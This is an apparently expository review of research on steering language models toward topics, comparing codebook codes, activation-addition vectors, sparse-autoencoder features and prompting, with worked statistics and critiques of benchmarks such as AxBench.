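Tamkin and colleagues write in the main text of their preprint that the topics enter "in a largely natural way", and the Stanford AI Lab summary makes a similar claim. In an appendix to the preprint, they describe the steered stories as "often incoherent", with topics that mostly enter grammatically. Both descriptions can be true if "natural" applies to the sentence in which the topic appears and not to the whole story. It is unclear how much of the incoherence comes from steering. The one unsteered story printed for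 comparison is coherent, but the model is very small and may often write incoherent stories without steering.

### Counting topics by searching for words

A text counted as mentioning a topic if a program found certain strings of letters in it. For six of the story topics, the only string was the topic's name, such as "dragon" or "fire", while the searches for the other five were looser.

| Topic | Strings that count as a mention | Examples of unintended matches |
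|---|---|---|
| Video game | game | a game of chess, the Olympic Games |
| Football | football, soccer, goal, stadium, fifa, player, trophy, league | the goals of a war, a piano player, "colleague" |
| Movie | movie, tv, television, film, media | newspapers as "media", "immediately" |
| Song | song, music, mtv | the music in a film |
| Princess | prince, crown, king, castle | a sandcastle, "looking" |

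Some of these unintended matches occur only if the program finds strings inside longer words. Tamkin and colleagues do not specify this, but it seems likely because the list for princesses contains "prince" and not "princess". A search for whole words would have missed "princess", so the program must at least have allowed extra letters after a match. If it also allowed them before a match, as an ordinary text search does, "king" matched "looking", "walking", "talking" and "thinking", which are common in children's stories. This could explain why 40% of unsteered stories seemed to be about princesses when only 2.5% mentioned dragons.

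Such errors do not necessarily exaggerate the effect of steering. Let t be the share of stories that really mention the topic, and q the share that contain an accidental match. If the two are unrelated, the share that the program counts is

1 − (1 − t)(1 − q)

In the worst case, every match in the unsteered princess stories was accidental, so t = 0 and q = 0.4. If accidental matches were just as common in the steered stories, a counted share of 87.5% means (1 − t) × 0.6 = 0.125, which gives t = 0.79. The true share would then have risen from 0% to 79%, a larger gain than the counted rise from 40% to 87.5%. Accidental matches would exaggerate the gain only if steering made them more common, for example by making the stories longer.

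The searches can also miss texts that are clearly about the topic. The steered passage about the Grammy Award mentions a gospel album, a studio album and two singles, but the printed part does not contain "song", "music" or "mtv". Unless one of these words appeared later in the text, the program would have counted it as a failure. The true effect for songs may therefore be larger than reported.

A more serious problem is a match that is related to the topic but wrong. If the 18 video-game codes represented games of all kinds, including sports, steering with them would still raise the count for "game". The 55% and 75% are therefore evidence only for games in general, although the printed sample, which mentions a console and SimCity, is evidence for video games in particular. Likewise, a text about ice hockey could match the football terms "goal", "player", "league" and "trophy". The search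 terms for dragons, slides, flowers, fire and babies are unlikely to produce such matches, and these more reliable results are also among the largest.

### How much of the rise could be chance

Tamkin and colleagues say only that they generated "many" texts, but each percentage in the table almost certainly comes from 40. All 26 percentages are multiples of 2.5%, which is one text in 40. With 20 texts per condition, values such as 2.5% and 47.5% would be impossible. With 80, the results would go up in steps of 1.25 points, so about half should fall between the multiples of 2.5%, but none do. Assuming 40 texts per condition, mentions of fire rose from 1 text to all 40, mentions of football from 3 to 19 with the one-code version, and mentions of songs from 8 to 13.

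Another 40 texts would give somewhat different counts. For two shares p₁ and p₂, each from n texts, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For songs, p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.325 and n = 40, so the observed gain is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.7 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or 19 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anything from −7 to 32 points.

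This formula works badly near 0% and 100%. A topic found in 0 of 40 texts would add no uncertainty, although the next 40 might well mention it. The intervals below therefore come from Newcombe's method, which handles such cases better and gives almost the same interval for songs. All numbers are percentage points.

| Topic | Gain, one code | 95% interval | Gain, all codes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
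| Video game | 52.5 | 34 to 67 | 72.5 | 54 to 84 |
| Football | 40 | 21 to 56 | 87.5 | 71 to 94 |
| Movie | 15 | −6 to 34 | 62.5 | 42 to 75 |
| Song | 12.5 | −7 to 31 | 65 | 45 to 77 |

The one-code gains for movies and songs could be chance. Of the 80 texts in the movie comparison, 17 steered and 11 unsteered texts mentioned films. By an exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 24% of the time if the codes had no effect. The figure is 31% for songs, where the split was 13 to 8, and about 0.01% for football, where it was 19 to 3.

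The experiment was too small to tell whether the one-code version failed for movies and songs, since both intervals also include gains of 30 points. If steering raises mentions of songs from 20% to 32.5%, an experiment would need about 190 texts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The advantage of all-codes over one-code replacement is also uncertain for video games, because a difference as large as the one between 55% and 75% would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

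The gains for all seven story topics are too large to be chance. The smallest, for friends, is 32.5 points, with an interval of 11 to 50. The interval for princesses is 27 to 63, and the intervals for the other five topics all start above 40.

These intervals account only for random sampling, not for how Tamkin and colleagues chose the topics in the table, which they do not explain. Their list of search terms includes an eighth story topic, "Tom & Sam", for which they report no result. They may have left it out because two characters' names are not really a topic. But if they dropped other topics because steering failed, the table would overstate how often the method works on a topic picked in advance. It would still be good evidence about fire and dragons, because choosing which topics to report could not plausibly produce a rise from 1 in 40 to 40 in 40.

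### The missing controls

The 2023 preprint includes no random-code control, no measure of fluency and no comparison with prompting. Each would address a different doubt.

In a random-code control, researchers would activate the same number of codes in the same heads but choose them at random. They would need to choose from codes the model regularly uses, because many codes are rarely or never active and the later layers may never have learned to respond to them. An arbitrary disturbance is very unlikely to explain the dragon results, but it might explain part of the rise in common topics. A disturbed model might default to the most ordinary words, and "friend" is one of them in a children's story. A disturbed Wikipedia model might stop following the prompt and write a typical article, and more than a quarter of its unsteered texts already matched the search for movies. The control therefore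 matters most for friends, princesses, movies and songs.

The codes for other topics would be an even better control, since they are also real codes that are active over long stretches of text. Without generating any new text, the researchers could search the football texts for films, the film texts for songs, and so on, for all sixteen combinations of the four Wikipedia topics. If the codes are specific, each topic should become more common when its own codes are active and stay near its baseline otherwise. The search terms would have to be stricter, because articles about football often use the word "game". For now, the evidence of specificity in the larger model is the printed samples, such as the two different continuations of "The war was fought".

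A fluency score is necessary because the word search ignores everything else in the text. A page that repeated "fire" over and over would count the same as a good story about a fire. Readers could rate the texts without knowing which were steered, or one could calculate how probable they are under the unsteered model. This check matters most for the all-codes version, which makes the output of the affected heads independent of the text. That version had the highest success rates in the larger model, from 75% to 95%, but the preprint seems to contain no sample of its writing. The four Wikipedia samples are listed with 18, 18, 12 and 17 codes, which are the numbers for the one-code version.

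Tamkin and colleagues call the topic experiment an "initial investigation" into whether the codes have a causal role or merely accompany their topics. It is convincing evidence of a causal role for the topics that were rare before steering. In a summary for the research organisation FAR.AI, Tamkin and colleagues make a stronger claim, that activating "the code" for a concept such as dragons makes the network write about it "most of the time". The 65% result supports "most of the time", but it took eight codes rather than one. The version of the paper they published in 2024 extends the steering claim from topics to the gender of pronouns.

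How useful the codes are for control depends on the alternatives, the most obvious of which is putting the topic in the prompt. A story that begins "Once upon a time, there was a dragon" is about a dragon from its first sentence, without any change to the network. Tamkin and colleagues note that some models do not respond well to prompts and that prompting may not always be enough, but they do not compare prompting with their codes. Later researchers have compared prompting with sparse autoencoders. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses prompting as a baseline, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes an earlier finding that prompting steers a model much more effectively than sparse-autoencoder features do.

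## How well do sparse-autoencoder features control topic, compared with prompting and other methods?

Prompting controls topic better than sparse-autoencoder features do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored both on a scale from 0 to 2, and prompting averaged 0.89 while the features averaged 0.17. Other researchers have since got much better results by choosing the features more carefully, though still not as good as prompting. Well-chosen features bring in the topic almost as reliably as a prompt does, so most of the remaining difference seems to come from the damage steering does to the rest of the answer.

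### Two early demonstrations

Steering towards a topic does not require a learned dictionary. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, steered GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, towards weddings with a vector they made from two short prompts. They ran the model on the word "weddings" and then on a blank space, and recorded the residual stream at the same layer both times. The difference between the two activations, h₊ − h₋, became the steering vector. On a new prompt, they added it to the activation h at that layer:

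h′ = h + c (h₊ − h₋)

The number c is the steering strength. They added the vector only near the start of the prompt, so it could affect later tokens only through attention. Tamkin and colleagues instead activated their codes at every token.

Without steering, about 2% of completions of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" contained a word such as "bride", "marriage" or "honeymoon". With the vector added at layer 6, more than 90% did. The steered rate is close to the best results with topic codes, but it comes from a single prompt and the most effective of the layers tested.

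The method worked less well on other topics. Turner and colleagues made a vector from a single word for each topic, generated 100 completions with it and 100 without, and had GPT-3.5 judge which ones were about the topic. At a strength of 2, steering raised the frequency of most topics by 5% to 20%, but "art" did not reach that range. Too much strength also made the text incoherent. For example, a wedding vector at a strength of 100 produced "This is my wedding" among meaningless fragments.

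They also used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, to check whether the vector merely acts like an extra word in the prompt. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones.

| Change in GPT-2-XL's perplexity | Wedding-related sentences | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| adding the wedding vector | −12.5% | −0.6% |
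| putting "weddings" before the sentence | −11% | +13.2% |

The vector made the model better at predicting text about weddings without making it worse at predicting other text, while the extra word did not do both. This is evidence that the two work differently, but only weak evidence that vectors are better than prompts, because a stray word in front of an unrelated sentence is a poor prompt and GPT-2-XL is a text predictor that does not reliably follow instructions.

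The best-known demonstration with a sparse autoencoder is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. This would be a complete success if measured only by mentions of the bridge, although the model was giving false answers about itself.

### How AxBench scores a steered answer

Wu and colleagues designed AxBench to measure the effect on the topic and the damage together. They gave the model ordinary requests from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of instructions, and steered its answers towards a concept that usually had nothing to do with the request. A language model then judged each answer and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities:

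- concept: whether the answer naturally includes the target concept
- instruction: whether it responds to the request
- fluency: whether it is correct English.

If C, I and F are the three scores, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that scores 2 on each of the three criteria gets an overall score of 3 / (½ + ½ + ½) = 2. If its fluency score falls to 1, the overall score falls to 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. An answer that scores 1 on all three gets an overall score of 1.

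AxBench gives an answer an overall score of zero if it scores zero for concept, instruction or fluency. In *Steering LLMs?*, their reply to AxBench, Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen asked a model for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, while steering it with a feature for China. The model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The answer got 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for instruction. An ordinary average would be 1, the same as for an answer that did everything passably. But AxBench uses the harmonic mean, which is close to zero whenever one of the scores is. With an instruction score of 0.01, the overall score would be 3 / (1/2 + 1/0.01 + 1/1) ≈ 0.03, and with an instruction score of 0, the benchmark sets it to 0.

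This scoring suits the question of control, since a guide to Beijing doesn't help someone who asks about Montgomery. It also makes steering strength critical. If the strength is too low, the concept doesn't appear and C is zero. If it is too high, the model ignores the request or writes nonsense, and I or F is zero. A method does well only if it avoids all three failures over some range of strengths in between.

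AxBench is therefore much harder than the test Tamkin and colleagues used for their codes. Their stories could be about anything, so a dragon could easily fit in, but AxBench requires the model to work the concept into an answer about something else. The Golden Gate answer would probably score zero for following the instruction, and the story about a cake on a slide might well score zero for fluency.

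### What the benchmark found

Wu and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, at two layers each, in versions trained to follow instructions. They compared the features with several other methods, of which these four matter most here:

- Prompting: another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it in front of the request.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation): a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each large weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that W becomes W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin matrices have a width of 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million.
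- Difference-in-means: the steering vector is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that do not. It is a version of the wedding vector that uses many examples instead of one pair.
- ReFT-r1: a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, which also steers along a single direction, but trains that direction so that the model produces text with the concept.

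The table gives the average overall scores.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

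If every successful answer scored 1.5 and every other answer 0, the features' average of 0.165 would mean that 11% of answers succeeded, compared with 60% for prompting. In direct comparisons with the features, prompting won about 95% of the time, LoRA 82% and difference-in-means 59%.

Prompting worked much better in the larger model than in the smaller one, as one would expect if larger models are better at following instructions, while the features did about equally badly in both. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to respond to prompts but not to altered activations. That explains why prompting wins, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to control a model, because the models people use have had this training.

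ReFT-r1 also steers with a single direction, yet it scores more than three times as high as the sparse-autoencoder features. The features' poor scores therefore can't be explained by a single direction being too crude to put a concept into an answer. The difficulty must lie in finding the right direction, and neither minimizing an autoencoder's reconstruction loss nor taking a difference of averages selects for directions that steer well.

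A feature might also fail because its label is wrong. The concepts in AxBench are feature labels taken from Neuronpedia, a public website where language models have written short descriptions of the features in many autoencoders. If a feature labelled "baseball" really represents statistics, steering with it will produce statistics, and the benchmark will score it as a failure. Wu and colleagues name the quality of the labels as a caveat. It is a serious one because they also found that the features were not competitive at detecting concepts in existing text, and a correctly labelled feature should at least be active when its concept is present.

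### Choosing the features from labelled text

Jørgensen and Hansen therefore started with texts that people had already labelled and looked for features that matched, rather than starting with a feature and asking a language model to describe it. The texts were posts and comments from 11 forums of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that cover subjects such as cooking, law and sports. The candidate labels were the tags that users add to their posts, such as "baseball".

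For every post, Jørgensen and Hansen calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and counted the feature as predicting the tag if that share exceeded a threshold. They tried thresholds from 5% to 95% for each feature and tag, and kept the one that gave the best match. Tamkin and colleagues used a similar method to find topic codes, but required a code to be active on more than half of the tokens.

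The usual measure of such a match is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature catches, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of untagged posts on which it gives a false alarm. Jørgensen and Hansen used a calibrated version, which multiplies FP by a weight:

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

π is the share of posts that have the tag, and π₀ is a constant set to 0.001. Suppose that 50 of 5,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so π = 0.01 and w is about 10. One feature identifies 40 of the 50 posts, with 10 false positives. Another identifies only 30, with one false positive.

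| | TP | FN | FP | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad feature | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Specific feature | 30 | 20 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The ordinary score is higher for the broad feature, which may represent sport in general, and the calibrated score is higher for the specific one. Specificity matters more for steering, because a feature for sport in general could just as easily produce an answer about tennis.

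Jørgensen and Hansen then dropped tags with too few posts and features that a quick test suggested had little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at layers 17 and 32 by clamping the chosen feature at every token. For each pair, they tried 20 strengths, from 100 to 575, on 20 requests. They used some of the requests to choose the strength and the others to score it, so the choice did not inflate the result.

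On several forums, the features scored around 0.6, about the same as LoRA had scored on this model in AxBench. Features in the same model had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 in AxBench. But prompting also did better with the new labels than with the old ones, and it still scored higher than the features. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, but they report a general improvement that includes layer 17, so they probably did not just fit the procedure to one layer.

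It is less clear that the features match LoRA. The LoRA score comes from expressing AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. If the tags are easier for prompting, they are probably easier for LoRA too. A fair comparison would train LoRA on the tags, and it might well outperform the features again.

### Why the scores improved

Jørgensen and Hansen changed several things at once, so their result could be due to better labels, simpler concepts, a better choice of features, or a strength adjusted to each feature.

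Steering strength is probably the least important explanation. Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all the features, which would have been a real handicap. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 randomly chosen features under their Neuronpedia labels and got scores largely consistent with those in AxBench. It seems likely that they adjusted the strength for each of these features too, and if so, the adjustment alone made little difference.

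The concepts did become simpler. A Stack Exchange tag is usually a word or two, such as "dinosaur" or "alcohol", while labels on Neuronpedia are often long and abstract. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez et al., 2025), which used labels from the same site, gives examples such as "references to labor conditions and economic structures". Working that into a recipe is hard with any method, and so is judging whether an answer has done it. The improvement in prompting supports this explanation, because prompting uses no features and could have gained only from the change of concepts.

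But simpler concepts cannot be the whole explanation, because the features gained more than prompting did. This is clearest in the concept score alone, where prompting had a large lead over the features with Neuronpedia's labels, but lost most of it with the tags. If the tags were only easier to express, the features would have no particular reason to catch up.

The choice of features also mattered. Jørgensen and Hansen restored the original Neuronpedia labels of the features their procedure had selected, then compared these features with random ones. The selected features still steered better. Apparently, some features are better for steering than others regardless of their labels, and a procedure that looks for a close match with a common topic tends to find them. Results changed little when the procedure also tested the features' influence on the output, or when the autoencoder had more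 or fewer features active at once.

AxBench estimates how well a feature works when someone picks it by its label, while Jørgensen and Hansen estimate how well the best matches work, out of about 131,000 features and all the tags on a forum. Their result is therefore less useful for control than it sounds, because someone who wants the model to write about a particular topic may find that no feature matches it well, whereas a prompt can name any topic. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to get good steering from a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a different set of autoencoders.

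### What steering does to the rest of the answer

If the features introduce the topic almost as reliably as prompting but have a lower overall score, they must score lower on instruction or fluency. The answers Jørgensen and Hansen print show how this happens. They picked these examples at random but chose steering strengths that had a visible effect.

| Feature | Request | What the model wrote | C | I | F | Overall |
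|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | "good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then a warning about drinking | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dinosaur | names for a channel about graduate schools | names for a channel about dinosaurs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Poster | a review of a symphony concert | a review in which the orchestra performs posters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | places to visit in Montgomery | a guide to Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
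| Ornithology | the history of Walt Disney | a life of Disney as a bird | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the answer about alcohol in the table would be useful to the person who asked. In the others, the feature's topic displaced the subject of the request or got mixed up with it. If a prompt tells the model to mention posters in a concert review, the model can find a sensible place for them, such as the foyer. The feature pushes every token towards posters, even where the model would otherwise have written "music". Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and do not recommend it for practical applications.

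Some researchers value steering as a causal test of a feature's label. The concept score is the relevant measure for this purpose, and prompting cannot replace steering, because a successful prompt reveals nothing about what any feature does. The low scores in AxBench raise a different problem for this use of steering, because they suggest that many of the published labels do not describe what the features do to the output.

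The judge also makes scoring errors. It gave zero for concept to a text about Disney's life as a bird that grew up among finches, although the text is surely related to ornithology. It also gave zero when a feature for cavalry changed a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, and when a feature for Spain made the model write a comment in Spanish in computer code. Because a zero for concept makes the whole score zero, such errors can lower a method's average considerably. They may lower scores more for features than for prompts, since a prompted model tends to name the concept outright. In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, Danish students scored some of the answers somewhat more generously than the judge did, but the trial found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method.

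### Steering with many features at once

AxBench and the reply to it both steer with one feature at a time. A topic such as football may be too broad for a single feature. Tamkin and colleagues activated 4 to 18 codes for each topic. Zheng and colleagues combined many features into one vector for each topic, and tested whether this works better than using only a few.

Zheng and colleagues began with topic models, statistical methods for finding the themes in a collection of documents. In the classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic is a weighted set of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Zheng and colleagues replaced the words with features. They ran each document through Gemma 2 9B, applied an autoencoder with about 16,000 features at layer 10, and counted how often each feature was strongly active, meaning above the 80th percentile of its nonzero values. They removed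 features for things like grammar and formatting, which left about 8,750. The topic model then grouped these into 50 or 100 topics and gave each feature a weight β in each topic.

The steering vector for a topic is the weighted sum of its features' directions, scaled to a length of 1:

s = (β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …) / |β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …|

To steer, they first remove whatever the activation already contains along s, and then add a fixed amount λ:

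x′ = x + (λ − (x − b) · s) s

Here b is the autoencoder's constant vector. The formula has the same form as the one for clamping a single feature, with s replacing the feature's direction and (x − b) · s replacing its activity.

For example, suppose a topic has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and weights 3 and 4. The weighted sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, so s = (0.6, 0.8). Take the activation (2, 1), with b = 0 and λ = 5. Its component along s is already 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so steering adds another 3 and gives (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4). With λ = 0, steering would subtract 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leave (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along s. A strength of zero therefore removes the topic rather than leaving the model unchanged.

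Although the features come from layer 10, Zheng and colleagues apply this change at every layer and every token. That is a far more extensive intervention than setting one feature at one layer, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of Jørgensen and Hansen.

One of the topics found in Wikipedia articles covers achievements and statistics in college and professional sports. The table shows what the model wrote after "A text about" as the steering strength for this topic increased, along with the average perplexity across all the Wikipedia topics. Perplexity is measured on the steered text using the unsteered model.

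| Strength λ | Subject of the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| not steered | – | 6.24 |
| 10 | the history of a place and its customs | 6.43 |
| 20 | a rumour about the coronavirus on WhatsApp | 7.04 |
| 30 | a rumour about the 2018 NBA draft | 7.72 |
| 40 | an NBA All-Star Game | 9.23 |
| 50 | "the best-selling player in college basketball" | 13.03 |

The topic appears at a strength between 20 and 30, and at 50 the model writes about sport but no longer makes much sense. Zheng and colleagues conclude that perplexity stays close to normal and that steering preserves fluency. This is reasonable up to a strength of about 30, where perplexity was 20% to 43% above normal, depending on the collection of documents. At 50, it was 1.8 to 3.2 times the normal level. Part of any increase is harmless, because even well-written text about basketball is less predictable when nothing prompted the model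 to write about it. That part should level off once the text is fully on topic, but the measured perplexity kept rising at an increasing rate.

To test steering, Zheng and colleagues generated several texts for each topic, steered at different strengths, and the same number of unsteered texts. A language model then picked the text that best fitted a summary of the topic. For topics from latent Dirichlet allocation, it picked a steered text in 84% to 99% of trials, depending on the collection. If steering had no effect, the expected rate would be 50%.

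These figures can overstate how often a single steered text is on topic, because steering had several chances in every trial. Suppose each trial had five texts of each kind, one for each strength in the table, that strengths of 10 and 20 never worked, and that each of the three higher strengths produced the topic half of the time. At least one of the three texts would then be on topic in 87.5% of trials. If the judge chose at random in the rest, it would pick a steered text in 94% of trials overall. So a 94% win rate is possible even if steering fails at least half of the time at every strength. The three higher strengths did account for 80% of the wins, compared with the 60% expected if strength made no difference.

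The comparison of many features with few uses a different measure. For each topic, Zheng and colleagues took documents about it and the same number about other topics, and calculated how probable each was under the steered model. They then averaged the difference in log-probability:

Δℓ = average of [log p(document on the topic) − log p(document on another topic)]

Δℓ increased with steering strength, as it should if steering makes the model more inclined to write about the topic. It was negative at λ = 0, where the intervention removes the topic. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with vectors made from only the one, five or ten features with the largest weights, but the vector with all the features produced the largest differences.

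This is good evidence that the features with smaller weights contribute. Stronger steering probably does not explain the result, because every vector has a length of 1, so the same λ should add the same amount whether a vector combines one feature or thousands. But the result depends on how broad the topics are. A topic model finds themes that run through whole documents, and one of the topics in a set of bills from the US Congress combines immigration status, government policy and working conditions. No single feature could represent all of that, so using only one is bound to work badly. One feature might be enough for a narrow topic like dragons.

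The measure also uses the probability the model assigns to existing documents, rather than the text it generates. A vector built from thousands of features could make a collection's vocabulary and style more probable without making the generated texts more clearly about the topic. Scoring texts generated with one feature and with all of them on AxBench's three qualities would show whether this happens.

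Zheng and colleagues did not include a prompted model in any of their steering experiments. Adding one would have been easy, because they already had a one-sentence summary of every topic to put in the prompt, and the same judge could have compared the results.

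## Should the units be built into the model or extracted from it?

To steer or study a particular existing model, researchers have to extract the units, because building them in produces a different and usually less accurate model. For a new model, either approach is possible. Built-in units can make it easier to see how each one affects the output, but there is no good evidence that they steer better than extracted ones. In two of the built-in designs, some or all of the units had little effect on the text until researchers added training to strengthen that effect.

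### Points and directions

Tamkin and colleagues describe codes as points and sparse-autoencoder features as directions. They prefer points partly because one direction can carry several signals. Suppose a later layer takes a feature's strength x, computes x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7, and responds to whichever is largest. At x = 0.5 the largest is x, at 1.5 it is 2x − 1, and at 3 it is 5x − 7. The layer can therefore treat low, medium and high strengths as three unrelated features, and a label that fits one range would be wrong for the others. Codes don't have this problem because they don't vary in strength.

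A researcher who looks only at strongly active features may also miss information carried by weakly active ones. In a codebook, codes outside the top k contribute nothing, so a list of the k active codes fully describes the codebook's output, though not what reaches later layers by other routes.

For steering, the main advantage of a code is that its size is fixed, so there is no steering strength to tune. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that, for every model and method tested, success first rises and then falls as the steering strength increases. With one of the methods, the strengths that worked for Llama 3.2 3B were less than a twentieth of those for the other two models, so a value that works in one model may be useless in another.

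Codes shorten this search, but a researcher still has to choose how many copies to insert. The better results with all-codes replacement suggest that this number matters.

### What on/off units give up

Tamkin and colleagues concede that points have problems too, since a network might use codes in combination. For example, codes 1 and 2 together might mean happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together mean cars. Activating code 1 alone would then produce neither. They think complicated combinations are unlikely, because the codebook selects codes simply by their similarity to the activation, and they note that features could combine in the same way.

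The opposite problem, several features sharing one code, did occur in their state-machine model. A larger codebook or a k that varies with the input might reduce the sharing, but they don't know whether either would solve the problem.

Fixed codes also don't naturally express degree, so a network needs several codes to do so, either active together or each standing for a different level. Tamkin and colleagues cite how well their models predict text as evidence that networks can cope with this limit. The larger model lost accuracy, which weakens this argument, although the loss could come from the small number of active codes rather than their fixed size.

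In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested the effect of fixed values more directly by training sparse autoencoders whose features could only be 0 or 1. These features were easier to interpret than ordinary ones, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately, and more of them were active extremely often without any clear meaning. When Quirke and colleagues adjusted the interpretability scores for how often features were active, the ordinary autoencoders came out slightly ahead. They suggest that some mixing of meanings may be unavoidable, so removing intermediate values does not guarantee clearer units.

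Finally, fine-tuning with codebooks creates a new network, so a code may have a clear causal role there but no counterpart in the original model. This matters little to someone who only wants a steerable story generator, but it means codebooks can't show how a model already in use works.

### The price of codebooks

The table shows how well different versions of the 410-million-parameter model predicted Wikipedia text. The topic experiments used the version in the second row.

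| Model | k | Next-token accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | – | 50.52% | 2.41 |
| 410M, attention codebooks | 8 | 46.68% | 2.74 |
| 410M, attention codebooks | 64 | 48.44% | 2.55 |
| 410M, MLP codebooks | 100 | 42.47% | 3.03 |
| 410M, MLP outputs split into 16 parts, each with its own codebook | 64 | 48.46% | 2.57 |
| 160M, no codebooks | – | 46.75% | 2.72 |

The steered model lost 3.84 percentage points of accuracy, which put it level with a model less than half its size. Its perplexity rose from about 11.1 to 15.5. The codebooks also added about 246 million parameters to the original 410 million, because there are 384 codebooks of 10,000 codes, and each code has 64 numbers to match a head's activation.

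Raising k to 64 recovers almost half of the lost accuracy, but each code is then a much smaller part of the sum, so replacing one should have less effect. Accuracy also fell less in the children's-story model, from 59.27% to 57.91%. Tamkin and colleagues call the codebook models "still strong", which is fair for this small model but overstates how well the large one performs.

Codebooks reportedly slow generation by 34% to 69%. The 34% figure comes from a 70-million-parameter model. A 410-million-parameter model slowed by 69%, from 14.8 tokens per second to 4.6. With FAISS, a software library that speeds up the search for the most similar codes, it slowed by 51%, to 7.2 tokens per second.

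Tamkin and colleagues argue that codebooks can still be more efficient than sparse autoencoders, since a codebook adds up only k entries, while some autoencoders compute a weighted sum over the whole dictionary. But steering with an extracted feature doesn't require running the whole autoencoder. Adding a multiple of the feature's direction takes one vector addition per token, and clamping takes an additional dot product to compute the feature's current activity.

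When Tamkin and colleagues froze the Wikipedia model and trained only its codebooks to predict text, accuracy fell to 31.22%. When they trained the codebooks only to reconstruct the frozen model's activations, it fell to 28.35%.

These results show that eight fixed-size codes per head are a poor replacement for the original activations, but codes extracted from a frozen model might still be useful for steering. Researchers could keep the reconstruction error, as they do with sparse autoencoders, by subtracting one code, adding another and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The unsteered model would then predict text exactly as before.

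### Discrete units without retraining the model

Later researchers have trained discrete dictionaries on the activations of existing models. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant difference in reconstruction between its binary autoencoder and the baselines, and fewer features that are active almost all the time than in a typical sparse autoencoder. Quirke and colleagues found the opposite on both points. Their autoencoders differ in more than one way. For example, the binary autoencoder's training loss has an extra term that discourages constantly active features. Discreteness alone may therefore not determine either result.

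*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) is closer to the original codebooks. It uses vector quantization to map a model's representations to a learned codebook of concepts. To avoid unused codes, which were also common in the codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues, it starts each code at the centre of a cluster of real activations instead of at a randomly chosen activation. This typically makes training faster and more stable. Tamkin and colleagues tried this kind of initialisation and found no benefit, but they were also fine-tuning the network, so its activations could adapt to the codes.

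An unmodified model's own neurons can also serve as units for steering. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) and *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021), Suau and colleagues looked for "expert" neurons, whose activity predicts whether a text contains a concept. They steered the model by fixing the most predictive of these neurons at their typical values for texts that contain the concept, whatever the input.

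Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule. For a text x and a concept c,

p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) · p(x)

The first factor on the right is high when the text is about the concept, and the second is high when the text is plausible. Forcing expert neurons on is meant to increase the first factor, while the rest of the network maintains the second.

Suau and colleagues ranked 414,720 neurons in GPT-2 Large by how well they detected the concept "bird", then forced increasing numbers of the top-ranked neurons to activate. Birds became more prominent in the sample sentences until about 200 neurons (0.048% of the total) were on. With more neurons on, the sentences were no longer plausible.

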